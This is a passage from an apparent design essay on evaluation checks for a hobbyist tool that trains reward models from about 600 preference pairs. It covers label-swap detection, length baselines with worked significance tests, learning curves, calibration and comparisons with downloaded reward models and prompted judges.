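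The tool can check whether the chosen and rejected columns are swapped by scoring all 600 pairs with an existing reward model before training. General reward models usually agree with more than half of a person's choices, so agreement below about 40% suggests a swap. It could also mean that the annotator has unusual taste, or dislikes the long responses that the existing model prefers. The tool should therefore show the user five pairs, ask whether the labels look right and wait for an answer before training. This check catches an error that held-out accuracy misses. It should run separately on each imported file, because a small reversed file could go unnoticed in a larger set.

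### A worked case

Suppose a hobbyist trains a reward model on 480 pairs, and the model ranks 85 of the 120 held-out pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 71%, with a 95% interval of ±8 points, so it is better than guessing. With 70 or fewer correct, the interval would have included 50% and the tool would have shown a warning.

For the length baseline, the tool first checks whether the longer or the shorter response won more often in the training pairs. Here the longer one did, and always choosing the longer response is right on 79 of the held-out pairs, or 66%.

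| | Length rule right | Length rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 64 | 21 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 20 |

The model and the length rule differ on 36 pairs. The model is right on 21 of them and the rule on 15. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.4), so this result does not show that the model is more accurate. That would have required the model to be right on at least 25 of the 36 pairs.

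The same table contains some evidence that the model has learned more than length. When the annotator chose the longer response, the model also picked it in 64 of 79 pairs (81%). When the annotator chose the shorter response, the model picked the longer one in 20 of 41 pairs (49%). If length were the only influence, these two rates should be similar. The gap of 32 points has a standard error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still partly reflect the size of the length differences, for example if the longer response tends to win when it is much longer. Repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length would help exclude this.

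The hobbyist may therefore have a useful model for choosing among drafts of equal length, where picking the longest doesn't help. For drafts of mixed lengths, picking the longest might work just as well as the model. A good tool would show the counts and state the result plainly, for example, "This test does not show whether your model is better than choosing the longer response."

If the proportions stayed the same, a larger test with about 460 held-out pairs would bring p just below 0.05. The hobbyist would need about 930 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size.

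Testing in five rounds, with a different fifth of the prompts held out each time, covers all 600 pairs and takes four more training runs but no new labels. If the proportions stayed the same, the model and the rule would differ on 180 pairs and split them 105 to 75, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. That p-value is approximate because the five models share most of their training data, and the result describes the training method rather than any one model.

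The words-only baseline works the same way, but the tool must choose the classifier's settings using only the training pairs. Otherwise, the baseline gets an unfair advantage, and the tool may warn about a reward model that is better than the baseline.

### More pairs and confidence

To estimate whether more labelling would help, the tool trains two further models on 120 and 240 of the 480 training pairs, again choosing whole prompts. It tests them on the same 120 held-out pairs. Suppose the three models get 77, 81 and 85 right. Each step adds only four correct answers, about the size of the random variation between training runs that Kaufmann and colleagues found with 580 pairs. The tool can report that accuracy rose, but should not predict accuracy at 1,200 pairs.

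Training each size three times would reduce random variation from training, but not the test's sampling error. In October 2026, Unsloth added a feature that trains up to four compatible language-model jobs together. The feature would suit this check if it also worked for reward models.

With TRL's defaults, the three runs make 45, 90 and 180 weight updates, so the models with less data also get less training. Extra passes over the smaller sets would equalise the updates but encourage memorisation. The simplest option is to keep the number of passes the same and state the number of updates beside each result.

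If accuracy stays flat, the tool should not report that the dataset is large enough, because easy cues or inconsistent labels can also flatten the curve. The repeated labels and the length baseline can help distinguish these explanations.

A calibration report needs more held-out pairs than the 600-pair case provides. With fewer than 200 held-out pairs, the tool should list the choices the model made with at least 90% confidence and count the mistakes, without calculating an expected calibration error (ECE). It should also show users which response won instead of a probability such as 94%. With 500 or more held-out pairs, it can report the ECE beside the value a perfectly calibrated model would typically get on a test of that size. Five rounds of testing would raise the number of held-out pairs in this case to 600, though the five models may differ in how confident they are.

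### Existing models and best-of-N winners

To compare the new reward model with an existing one, the tool first scores the 120 held-out pairs with both models and counts each model's wins on the pairs where they differ, as it does for the length rule. This is quick because there are only 240 responses to score. A general reward model could well match the 71% in the example, since a Skywork model did about as well on personal choices in the study by Ma and colleagues.

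The second part, RewardBench 2, is slower. It has 1,865 prompts with more than 7,000 responses in total. Training makes three passes through 480 pairs, so the model processes a response 2,880 times, and each time takes about three times as much computation as scoring alone. If the texts are of similar length, one run of the benchmark takes about as long as training. The tool could leave it off unless the user is fine-tuning an existing reward model.

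The last check tests the reward model on unlabelled text. The user supplies 20 prompts that are not in the dataset, the language model writes 16 responses to each, and the reward model picks the best one for each prompt. The tool then shows each pick beside a random response to the same prompt, without revealing which is which. If the user prefers the reward model's pick in at least 15 of the 20 comparisons, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Unsloth Studio already has a screen for comparing two models' responses side by side, which could be a template for this check.

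After the user has made the choices, the tool should reveal the winners and show them together, with their average length and the average length of all 320 responses. A fault that seems minor in one response becomes obvious when half the winners share it. A set of 20 winners has an 88% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of winners, but a fault that affects 1% will probably go unnoticed.

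A training tool should also warn users who plan to use reinforcement learning if their reward model and language model come from different families of networks. According to Lyngkhoi and colleagues, AlignTune can check for this. The check is sensible because Malik and colleagues got poor results from mismatched models. The tool could also include a question about mismatched prompts.

### Objections

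A list of passed checks could give users false confidence. Almost all the checks rely on the same annotator's labels, so a dataset from a consistent but unusual annotator will pass most of them. Users may also change the settings until every warning disappears, which gradually fits the model to the test pairs. The tool should therefore count how many models the user has tested on the same pairs and show that number beside the accuracy. It should not combine the results into a grade.

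An evaluation can also test the wrong model without anyone noticing. In a low-code tutorial, Hugging Face gave readers a sample command for evaluating their trained model, but the command named the original SmolLM2 model. Anyone who copied it unchanged would have tested the model from before training. A tool can prevent this by running the tests on the saved model file and displaying the file's name and date.

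The tool can also warn users too often. Suppose a reward model is truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the length rule, and the two disagree on 30% of pairs. A test with 120 held-out pairs will fail to detect the difference more than four times out of five. If nearly every small project gets the same warning, users will learn to ignore it. The tool can reduce this risk by stating how many more pairs, or which extra test, would probably settle the question.

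The checks also add labeling time. Sixty repeated labels take 18 minutes and 20 comparisons of winners take perhaps ten, on top of about three hours for the original 600 labels. The smaller training runs and the benchmark add less than two training runs' worth of computing. For many users, memory is the tighter limit. LLaMA Factory estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter network takes about 6 GB of memory for a 4-bit version with adapters, but up to 120 GB for full training. Scoring takes less memory than training the same model, so anyone who can train the model can also run the checks that only need scores.

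Holding out 120 of the 600 pairs leaves 480 for training. After the tests, the user can train a final model on all 600 with the same settings and number of passes. The final model will probably be slightly better, but no pairs remain to confirm this, so the tool should label the earlier accuracy as an estimate.

Some hobbyists will object to any tool that judges their preferences, and they have a good case. A low Safety score on RewardBench 2 or a strong preference for short answers may be what someone wants, so no check should block training because of what the user prefers. Requiring a record before publication is different, because it tells other people whose preferences the model was trained on without restricting what those preferences can be. Users who want to publish without a record can still export the file and upload it themselves.

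A general benchmark may measure the wrong qualities. The tool should show the benchmark's six category scores separately and never use their average to approve or reject a personal model. It should skip the benchmark for folk tunes in text notation.

### Using an existing model or a prompted judge

Some hobbyists do not need to train a reward model. They could download one, or describe their taste to a general language model and ask it to judge responses. Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of model on RewardBench 2 in 2025. They prompted each general model in two ways, asking it to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one separately, and reported the better result.

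| System | Type | Overall | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, built on Llama | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters | Trained reward model | 74.7 | 69.4 | 96.0 |

The small Skywork model scored close to Claude Opus 4 and can run on a home computer. Gemini was much better at maths but worse at detecting when an answer addressed a slightly different question. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini are both old now, and current general models are probably better judges. Weng and colleagues' checklist system, which uses newer models, has scored higher than the best reward model in this table.

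A prompted judge is easy to correct. If it rewards bullet points that the hobbyist dislikes, adding a sentence to the instructions may solve the problem, while a reward model would need new pairs and another training run. The hobbyist can also include some labelled pairs as examples, as long as they come from the training set. Rewriting the instructions after every look at the held-out pairs would inflate the judge's score on them, just as choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates a reward model's score.

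Cost and consistency are reasons to prefer a reward model to a large model used as a judge. Rating 16 drafts for each of 100 prompts takes 1,600 requests to a judge, which is manageable, but reinforcement learning may need millions of scores, which would be slow or expensive to get from a large model. A company can also change or withdraw an online judge, and some people will not want to send private writing to one. A judge that compares two responses may favour the first, so the tool should run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count it as a tie if the answer changes.

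As a middle course, the tool can fit a logistic regression with two inputs: the difference between an existing reward model's scores for the two responses, and the difference in their lengths. The regression has only two weights to estimate, so 480 pairs are plenty, and it can correct an existing model that favors longer answers than the user does. It cannot learn a preference that neither input reflects, such as a taste for unresolved endings.

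In the 600-pair case, the tool should test all of these options on the same 120 held-out pairs. If the trained model gets 85 right, a downloaded one 84 and a prompted judge 88, the differences are too small to show which is best, and the hobbyist can reasonably choose the cheapest or most convenient. Training a new model makes the most sense when existing ones do clearly worse on the hobbyist's pairs, or when the hobbyist can recognise a good response but cannot say what makes it good. Even someone who never trains a model needs about 100 labelled pairs to make this comparison.
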